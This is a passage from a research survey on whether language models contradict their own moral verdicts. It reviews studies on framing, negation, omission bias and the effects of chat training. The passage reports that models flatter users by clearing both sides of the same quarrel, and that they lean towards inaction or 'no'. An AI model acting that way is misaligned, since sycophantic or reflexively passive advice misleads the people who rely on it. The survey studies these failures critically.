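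Some developers also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for groups of labels that form cycles, then corrects them or gives them less weight if they contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycles are mistakes. But if they come from competence with a word like "better", the process settles the conflict before the new reward model is trained, and anyone who later measured cycles in the cleaned dataset would find fewer than the annotators had produced.

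## Tests in which language models contradict their own moral verdicts

Both stages of training could leave a chat model with inconsistent moral verdicts. Text prediction can preserve contradictions between contexts, and reward scores force consistency only among answers to the same request. Several teams have tested finished models for such contradictions, mostly by asking about the same case in two ways and comparing the verdicts.

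### Contradiction, framing and noise

A chat model usually samples its answers, so its verdict may change when someone repeats the question. A tester can measure this sampling noise by asking the same question several times.

A verdict may also change with the wording, which is called framing sensitivity. If the new wording adds or removes a relevant fact, the change can be reasonable. The model has contradicted itself only if both versions describe the same facts and the two verdicts cannot both be true.

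Wording often carries information the tester didn't intend. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, and a second version of his story ends with "I don't think I did anything wrong". The quarrel is the same, but the reader now knows he has no regrets and might blame him more for it.

### Both sides of the same quarrel

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict they were part of and other users judge whether they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used these posts to study how far models flatter their users. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were given 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of cases. They were more lenient than the forum, but they could have been applying a lenient standard consistently.

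To find a contradiction, a tester needs both parties' versions of the story. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both opposing sides in nearly half of the conflicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on both sides of the same disputes. They took 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and paired each with a version told by the other party. The models had to answer "YTA" if the narrator was at fault and "NTA" if not. Klem and Peters counted how often each model answered "NTA" to both versions.

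They tested each model through its chat website and through its API, the interface that software developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the API but only 43.0 per cent on the website. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both 24.2 percentage points more often on the website. Companies often add instructions and other features to their websites, but the study could not determine which of these made the difference. A rate measured through the API may therefore not hold for the website, or the reverse, even when the model has the same name.

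Sampling noise explains little of this. Klem and Peters asked the websites every question three times, and 91.4 per cent of the pairs got the same classification each time.

Some of the double acquittals may not be contradictions. The forum has a separate label for conflicts in which nobody is at fault, but the test did not offer it, so a model that consistently treated both parties as blameless would have had to answer "NTA" twice. A model that answered "NTA" to every question would also score 100 per cent, so DeepSeek's high figure may partly reflect a preference for that label.

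The two versions of a story can also differ in the information they give. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry because their mother went to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner first. The mother describes the same evening as a "much-needed night with my coworkers". Her version gives a reason to excuse her, if she really needed the break.

A model that clears both parties to a quarrel when one of them must be at fault contradicts itself. It may be reproducing human usage, because people who hear only one side may tend to believe it. If people don't do this, the contradiction is closer to a failure to settle on a consistent view.

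### "Should" and "should not"

Adding only the word "not" leaves much less room for new information. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store", answering each version 30 times.

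The two sentences cannot both be true, but both could be false if robbing the store were permissible but not required. Strictly speaking, a model contradicts itself if it agrees with both sentences, but not if it rejects both. Elkins and Chun's main measure counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the action and records how much the rate of support changes, so it does not distinguish between these two patterns. The table converts their figures back into rates of agreement.

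| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | What the two rates imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-8B) | 37% | 79% | At least 16% of paired answers accept both |
| Eight US commercial models (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) | 25% | 66% | At least 8% reject both |
| Four small open models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3, Phi-4-mini) | 24% | 23% | At least 54% reject both |

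The last column follows from arithmetic, allowing for rounding. If a model agrees with one sentence 37 per cent of the time and with the other 79 per cent, the rates add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of the pairs must include agreement with both sentences, however the answers are paired. These are real contradictions from capable models of late 2025.

The medical dilemmas contain more contradictions, although Elkins and Chun rate medicine as the most stable of their seven fields. In 41 per cent of answers, the commercial models (US and Chinese combined) agreed that the person should act, and in 93 per cent they agreed that the person should not act. They must therefore have accepted both statements in at least a third of the pairs. Each field had only two dilemmas, so this may not hold for medical questions in general.

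The small open models mostly rejected both sentences. They could have been treating the actions as optional, but two people who coded 198 answers from all the models found only one that did so. The coders also found that 31.8 per cent of the small models' answers gave reasons against their own decision, compared with 4.5 per cent for US models and 3.0 per cent for Chinese ones. For example, a model contradicts itself if it disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery would be wrong. The answer format made such contradictions easier because the models had to give their decision before their reasons.

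The coding also weakens the main result. By the original measure, the small models' support for the actions rose from 24 to 77 per cent when "not" appeared. But 39 of the 102 coded answers that this measure counted as support did not support the action. By the human coding, support across all the models was 34 per cent for the "should" version and 26 per cent for the "should not" version. Much of the rise under the original measure seems to come from decisions that did not match the reasons given for them.

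Elkins and Chun also used two longer sentences that mentioned the repairman's goal of saving his daughter. The US models rejected "He should not rob the store" in 98 per cent of answers, but they always agreed that he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. These answers seem contradictory, because if robbing the store to save her is wrong, then he should not rob it.

The researchers' index is the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of support across the four sentences, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.18, GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Two of the small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini, scored 0.86. All 16 models varied more than chance would explain, and the variation did not shrink when the researchers turned off random sampling. The longer sentences differ by more than the word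 "not", so the index does not measure contradiction alone.

These results fit failure to settle better than the other two outcomes, since the verdicts conflict and depend on which sentence the tester chooses. But they don't show that "should" causes the conflict. Elkins and Chun cite earlier research in which models mishandled negation in ordinary comprehension tests. A model that ignores "not" would give equally inconsistent answers about whether a door is open. To find out whether value words add to the inconsistency, a tester would need to give the same models matching sentences without those words.

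### Three prompts for one moral theory

A person who accepts a moral theory can still apply it inconsistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested for such inconsistency in three fairly small open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote four scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts per moral theory. The theories were deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express. The prompts only used a theory's typical vocabulary, without naming any theory or telling the model to adopt one.

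With the help of a Gemini model, the researchers translated each answer into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to the three prompts. Each tested model gave 12 pairs of answers per theory. The table shows how many of these pairs the researchers judged to conflict.

| Theory implied by the prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
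| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

Altogether, 19 of 108 pairs (18 per cent) conflicted. The paper's headline figure of 78 per cent comes from a single scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. In that scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store.

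Some of these conflicts are doubtful because the question "Is this morally correct?" refers to lying in one deontological prompt and to telling the truth in another. In the first, the question follows a statement that the lie violates a duty to tell the truth. In the second, it follows a statement that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

According to Llama's first answer, the moral correctness of the choice depended on motives and consequences. According to its second, it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. The researchers count the two answers as inconsistent because the first describes a basis for the decision and the second states an obligation, but both could be true.

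In another example, about a library budget, Llama called it "morally justifiable" to send money to small rural branches, which the researchers translated as an obligation. In its other answer, Llama allowed that favouring busy branches might be justifiable too. This conflicts with an obligation to fund the rural branches, but not with what Llama actually said, because two ways of spending a budget can both be justifiable.

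Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not separate framing effects from sampling noise. Their results may include some failures to settle, but the models could equally have discussed whichever considerations the prompt raised without reaching a firm verdict that a later answer could contradict.

### New narrators and new instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's own study is much larger and measures noise directly. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each one in 11 ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all kept the central conflict. Four models then chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed.

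Surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. Other edits added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

In a separate test, the researchers kept the stories the same and changed the protocol, the way they asked for a verdict. Under the standard protocol, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. Under one alternative, it gave the explanation first. Another moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put general instructions. Under the third, the model received only the story, with no instructions on how to reply, and another model sorted its reply into one of the five verdicts.

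The table shows how often verdicts changed. The protocol figures come from 100 unedited posts.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free reply | Disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 53.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 19.0% | 51.0% | 13.4% |
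| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 21.0% | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as mostly noise because 7.5 per cent is below the 8.3 per cent in the last column. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the last column counts a post if any of three answers differs from the others, while a surface edit has only one chance to change the verdict. If a model is choosing between two verdicts, the chance that one more answer differs from the most common of the first three is between a third and two thirds of the last column's figure. That puts the noise at roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent, which is below the 7.5 per cent for surface edits. For GPT-4.1, the effect is clear even without this correction.

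The effect of point of view is well above the noise, but not every change of verdict is a contradiction. A reader may suspect that someone describing their own quarrel has left out the worst parts. The same story told in the third person sounds like a neutral report, so the reader has less reason for suspicion. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, which may have caused some of the changes. They acknowledge that a rewrite can subtly alter what a story implies about people's intentions.

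Persuasive remarks changed 10.8 per cent of verdicts, and many of these changes may have been reasonable. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from no one being at fault to him being at fault. The new sentence suggests that he has not taken her complaint seriously, although it adds no detail about the tea.

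Moving the instructions is the clearest case because it adds nothing to the story. GPT-4.1 still changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, ten times the rate at which its verdicts differed between identical runs. "No one is at fault" and "the other party is at fault" cannot both be true of the same quarrel, so these changes are contradictions, apart from a small share that noise would explain. Asking for the explanation before the verdict is a little different because it may work like asking someone to think before answering.

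About 21 per cent of free replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The sorting may count a reply as clearing the narrator when it only offers sympathy and advice. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed on the exact verdict only 66.1 per cent of the time.

This affects the study's most striking figure, that a model gave the same verdict under all three protocols in only 35.7 per cent of cases. These are probably the alternatives to the standard protocol, including the free reply, because their reported rates of change are similarly high. Across the three protocols that did ask for a verdict, 64.8 per cent of verdicts on the unedited posts stayed the same.

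The models' verdicts were much less stable when blame was unclear. If a model had blamed no one, edits to the story changed its verdict 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent if it had blamed the other party. People may waver over borderline cases too, as the worker in the paint shop does. But the position of a prompt's instructions has nothing to do with who is at fault, so the part of the study that varied it is strong evidence of failure to settle, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025.

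### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This might make their verdicts depend less on how the question begins, and so reduce contradictions.

The evidence is mixed. On Elkins and Chun's index, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 and the ordinary version 0.47. The reasoning version's rates of agreement with the "should" and "should not" sentences also added up to almost exactly 100 per cent, as they would if a model always accepted one sentence and rejected the other.

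But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found little benefit in four older reasoning models, which changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts overall. The rates ranged from 17.2 per cent for o3-mini to 22.9 per cent for QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek R1 and Claude's extended thinking in between. These rates are only slightly lower than those for ordinary models when the researchers changed the order of the answer or moved the instructions.

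When a model showed signs of checking its conclusion under all three protocols, for instance by considering another interpretation, its verdicts agreed across protocols in only 37.9 per cent of cases. When it showed no such signs under any protocol, they agreed in 76.2 per cent. Different models tended to check themselves on the same stories, so the checking was probably a response to difficult cases rather than a cause of the contradictions.

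Klem and Peters tested newer models but limited or disabled reasoning where they could. They set Gemini to low reasoning effort, turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and did not enable it for Claude. Their results therefore don't show whether the 2026 models would still clear both parties after reasoning at length.

### Steadier verdicts on medical cases

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found much more stable verdicts. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options that favour different values, and had doctors review them. In one, a psychiatric patient can be held involuntarily to protect them or discharged to respect their autonomy. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered each case ten times. In 82 per cent of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine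 times out of ten.

The researchers then reworded the sentences that conveyed the values at stake, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words. Across three frontier models, the average flip rate stayed below 9 per cent at every level of rewording, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers repeated the original text and 23 per cent when they reversed the values in the sentences.

This conflicts with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results less than it may seem to. The older models they tested changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts after surface edits, which is in the same range. The large effects in their study came from changes in point of view and protocol. Chandak and colleagues also tried a different protocol, removing the instruction to choose one option. About 99 per cent of answers still recommended one, and the models remained highly consistent when asked the same question again. But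 a model can be consistent within each protocol and still give different verdicts between the two, so this does not test the kind of contradiction that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

Stable verdicts may also come from ignoring details. When the researchers reversed the values, the models kept the same recommendation 77 per cent of the time. Keeping it may sometimes have been right, since the other facts of the case could still favour it. But a model that always recommended treatment, whatever the patient wanted, would also do very well on the paraphrase test.

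Of the three outcomes, these results come closest to silent settlement. The models usually picked the same side of a hard dilemma. Their explanations typically acknowledged the conflict by mentioning values on both sides, but a user who saw a single answer would not learn how consistently the model favoured one side.

A model's verdicts on different cases may also conflict with one another. Chandak and colleagues summarise each model's choices with four weights, for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. They estimate the weights by adding them up for each option and fitting the totals to the model's choices. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these weights are consistent with one another even if the choices behind them are not. A model could put autonomy first in one case and last in a very similar one, and the method would still give autonomy a single weight.

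### Principles that cannot all be true

These studies tested models on quarrels, dilemmas and medical cases, where a consistent judge could give the same verdict however the tester asked. None of them used the population cases, Arrhenius's five conditions or any other set of principles that philosophers have shown to be inconsistent. A contradiction in these tests is therefore a flaw in how the model uses a value term, and need not come from the term itself.

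A model could also pass all of these tests and still have learned an inconsistent term. Suppose it always ranks A+ above A, Z above A+ and A above Z, whatever the wording, the order of the options or the protocol. Its flip rate would be zero, but its three verdicts would contradict each other. Tests that compare two versions of one question can't detect this, because the contradiction only appears across three questions.

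A better test would present each of the three comparisons to a model many times, in separate conversations and with the options in both orders. It would also ask the model to rank all three worlds at once and to say whether "better" is transitive. A model that had silently settled the inconsistency would reject one of the comparisons every time and give a ranking that matched the other two. Steady but conflicting answers would suggest that the model was reproducing people's inconsistency, provided people gave the same answers. Answers that depended on which world came first would suggest that the model had failed to settle it.

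The tester could include similar questions about crates of gold to check that large numbers were not the problem. The tester would also need to disguise the cases, for example as three plans for a new town, because the words "barely worth living" may prompt a model to summarise the literature on the Repugnant Conclusion instead of judging the case.

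## Whether the contradictions come from human usage or from training

If a model's verdict on a world depends on which world was presented first, the model may not have learned a consistent use of "better", or it may have copied people, whose moral verdicts also depend on order. A tester can check by putting the same questions to people and models. If both contradict themselves on the same questions and about equally often, the model is probably reproducing human usage. If people don't contradict themselves on those questions, the model's contradictions have another source.

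Comparing a base model with a chat model can help show whether a contradiction comes from human usage or from later training. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has been trained further. Since a text predictor should reproduce the frequencies in what people write, a contradiction that is common in human usage should already appear in the base model. A contradiction that appears only in the chat model probably comes from the later training.

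### Order and wording effects in people

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless a rescuer kills one person instead. In Switch, the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack with one person on it. In Push, the rescuer pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar, and in Drop, the rescuer pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it. Each participant saw Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

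| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gave Switch and Push the same rating | 24% | 45% |
| Gave Switch and Drop the same rating | 46% | 70% |

A rating of 4 is neutral, so the average verdict on Switch moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers were no less affected than the others. Among 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent of those who saw Switch first rated their two cases equally, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw it second. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much.

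Wording had an even larger effect. Suppose that 800 people will die of a disease unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When this case, or a similar one about a nuclear accident, was described in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When it was described in terms of people saved, only 32 per cent did. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

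These percentages compare different groups of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons can't give an accurate estimate of how much framing changes one person's judgments. But the comparisons do limit what share of the philosophers could have been affected. Because chance decided which wording each philosopher saw first, the answers of roughly 47 per cent or more must have depended on which one they saw first. The share could be as high as 89 per cent if the wording pushed some people in the opposite direction.

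### Asking the same person again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then asked them again about a week later, changing only the characters' names. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched between being for and against the killing. The rate of reversal ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma. Fifty-four per cent of participants reversed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas.

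Most of these people do not seem to have changed their minds for a reason. Only 19 per cent of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them. In a third session, people who had already reversed a verdict were more likely to do so again, which we would not expect if they had reached a considered view.

The instability extends beyond cases about killing. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that verdicts on such dilemmas were about as stable as people's answers to two questionnaires about morality. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found that people's view of which of two acts was morally better could also reverse depending on how the researchers asked.

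A model that reversed 14 per cent of its verdicts would therefore not necessarily be less stable than people. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas changed only 3 per cent of their recommendations when asked again in the same words. But comparing them with people is not fair, because the dilemmas were different and people had a week between answers. A person's mood and circumstances can change in a week, while a model usually starts each conversation from the same state.

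### Why wavering is not enough to show that a word is inconsistent

People may waver for reasons unrelated to a word's meaning, so these results don't necessarily show that competence with words such as "good" or "should" involves conflicting principles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider measurement error, such as participants not taking the task seriously, and passing influences such as tiredness.

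Some changes may also be reasonable. For a case with 600 people at risk, David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the certain option is better under the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the same wording should then have had the same effect when it came second, but answers to the second case were closer to an even split. They also point out that experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

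Landy and colleagues compare the moral reversals they report to the reversals that psychologists find in consumer choices. If people also reverse their preferences between products, the cause may be how they make choices in general rather than how they understand moral words.

The order effect for Switch is more suggestive. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker tends to judge Switch more harshly, perhaps because the two cases look alike. The worker in the paint shop likewise moves a jar after noticing a similar one. The effect also survives expertise and reflection, as we would expect if a constitutive principle caused it. But an effect can persist without the term being inconsistent. Many optical illusions persist after we measure with a ruler, and we don't conclude from this that "longer" is an inconsistent term.

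Better evidence would be that nearly every speaker feels drawn to each of several principles that cannot all be true. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This doctrine would justify judging Push more harshly than Switch. Only about 60 per cent of the philosophers accepted it, which is far too few if competence disposes every speaker to accept it.

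The cause of human wavering matters less when we compare people with models. We should expect a text predictor to copy wavering that shows in people's writing, whether it comes from the meaning of a word or from tiredness.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how people and models respond to the same dilemmas. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 22 cases. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would.

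In nine of the cases, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, for example in deciding whether to save water during a drought. The models favoured the altruistic option more often than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. In these, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

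Psychologists call this preference omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting. People have the bias too, but it was stronger in the models. In standard dilemmas, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, the choice that saves more lives usually requires someone to act, which can hide the bias. A person who refuses to push the hiker may be following a rule against killing or may be reluctant to intervene. The models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain their answers.

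Another problem is that "no" often means inaction. The table separates "no" from inaction with an example adapted from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026). A driver has hit a deer, which is suffering badly, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

| If the driver does nothing | Question | Someone who wants the deer killed | Someone who always prefers inaction | Someone who always says "no" |
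|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you ask your friend to kill it? | Yes | No | No |
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you leave it as it is? | No | Yes | No |
| The friend kills it | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend kills it | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Cheung and colleagues tested logically equivalent versions of their dilemmas in a second study with 474 new participants. The models had a bias towards "no" as well as towards inaction, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception to the bias towards "no". Wording also influenced people somewhat, but they had no general tendency to answer "no".

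A third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to help a roommate. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models again showed both biases strongly, and people did not.

Only the bias towards "no" leads to outright contradictions. Someone who refuses both to ask the friend to kill the deer and to leave the deer as it is has ruled out every option. Always preferring inaction is consistent, though it conflicts with the view that only outcomes matter. Many philosophers reject that view and hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

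The small open models that Elkins and Chun tested often rejected both the "should" and the "should not" statement. A bias towards "no" might also explain this, because a model that tends to reject any statement would often reject both, even if it had no particular difficulty with the word "should".

### The same model before and after chat training

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. The chat model showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", but the base model and Centaur showed neither.

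This suggests that chat training caused the biases, and Maier interprets the result the same way. He told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers, and training on their ratings, is not enough to detect or avoid such problems.

Centaur and the chat model both learned from human judgments, but of different kinds. Centaur learned what people chose in experiments. People who rate a chatbot's answers judge whether they are good answers for a chatbot to give. Someone who would report a dishonest employer herself might still prefer a chatbot that advises a stranger to wait. A reward model trained on her ratings would favour inaction more than she does.

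However, chat training usually includes both example conversations that developers wrote or selected and human preferences between answers. The comparison doesn't show which of these introduced the biases, and it covers only one family of models.

The base model's apparent lack of omission bias is hard to interpret. If people have the bias and text prediction copies human usage, the base model should have it too. Perhaps the bias rarely shows in writing, since people seldom discuss a dilemma by answering "yes" or "no" to a fixed question. Or the base model may have handled the questions badly. A model that answered "yes" half the time, whatever the question, would show no bias, but it would not be reproducing human verdicts. To rule this out, a tester would need to check that the base model's answers vary with people's answers from one dilemma to the next.

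### Measuring omission bias with paired questions

Lee and colleagues tested for omission bias in more models and on many more dilemmas. They took 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas from an earlier collection and used GPT-5 to write two versions of each. In one version, the main character can start something, and in the other it will happen unless the character stops it. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, but inaction leads to a different one in each. A model shows omission bias if it recommends inaction in both versions.

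To find difficult cases, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer dilemmas from five moral perspectives, including utilitarianism and deontology. They kept the 218 in which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table shows results for ten of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
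| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

If a model's inconsistent answers were just noise, it should recommend action both times about as often as it recommends inaction both times. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 came close, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction both times in 17.9 per cent of cases and action both times in 0.5 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Within each of the three families, the larger model had less omission bias.

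The rates would be lower on less carefully selected dilemmas. For the eight models in the main test, the average rate of omission bias was about 30 per cent on the selected cases but 17 per cent on a random sample from the full set.

A more serious problem is that inaction always corresponds to "no" in this test. In the deer table, Lee and colleagues ask "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?", and "no" means doing nothing in both cases. A model that always answered "no" would therefore score 100 per cent for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found both omission bias and a bias towards "no" in chat models, so some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be the latter.

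They also tried four ways of prompting the eight models to think before giving a final answer. The figures are averages.

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
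| Answer, imagine the reversed case, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The two prompts that improved consistency let the models reason before answering. The other two asked for a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the models then rationalised an initial preference for inaction. Stating a principle did not help every model, though. It raised the smaller Llama model's rate of omission bias from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent.

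Since Lee and colleagues had no human participants and did not compare stages of training, their results can't show whether the models contradict themselves more than people do, or why.

### Other comparisons with people

Models do share some human patterns. People are less willing to sacrifice one person for several if they must do the harm with their own hands. *A moral Turing test* reports the same effect in two versions of GPT-3.5, which it compared with 30 human participants. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that models were more sensitive than people to this personal framing. This is another case in which models exaggerated a human tendency, but it isn't a contradiction, because pushing someone and flipping a switch are different acts.

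*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Updates did not reliably bring the models' preferences closer to people's. If models were reproducing human usage, we might expect newer versions to match people more closely.

The format of a question can affect all such comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Even giving people and models identical questions may not make the comparison fair, since a label that makes no difference to people can change a model's answer.

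### Reproduction or failure to settle?

The effect of personal harm is the one most likely to come from human usage, because people and models both show it, and it appeared in early models as well as later ones.

Omission bias is harder to classify. Chat models show it in the same direction as people, but more strongly, and the base version of Llama did not show it. Chat training may have introduced it through raters who have the bias themselves, in which case the models learned it from people, though not from their use of moral words. Or developers and raters may have favoured cautious advice, which would make the resemblance to human omission bias a coincidence.

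Models' bias towards answering "no" is the clearest sign of failure to settle. People don't share it, it depends on how the tester phrases the question, and it makes a model contradict itself. It probably has little to do with conflicting principles for "should" or "better", though confirming this would require testing models on matching questions that contain no value words.

Contradictions in chat models are therefore weak evidence that the models learned an inconsistent term from human usage. Base models provide better evidence, provided testers examine their probabilities as well as their answers. If 80 per cent of people agree that A+ is better than A, and 75 per cent agree that A is better than Z, a base model that has reproduced their usage should give "yes" roughly those probabilities. A tester could then repeat the measurement after each stage of chat training to see when the probabilities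 move away from those percentages.

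## What the learned value words would mean

A tester may follow a model through every stage of training, learn which human contradictions it reproduces and which it has resolved, and still not know whether its word "better" means what ours does. If the rules for a word conflict, nobody can follow them all, so breaking one doesn't prove that a speaker means something different by the word. Whether the meanings match depends partly on what an inconsistent term refers to, if anything.

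### The closest fit

Eklund (2014), in *Replacing Truth?*, starts from the usual account of words such as "and", on which the semantic value of such a word is whatever makes its rules correct. One rule for "and", for example, lets us infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet". But nothing can make all the rules for an inconsistent term correct, so on this account such a term would have no semantic value.

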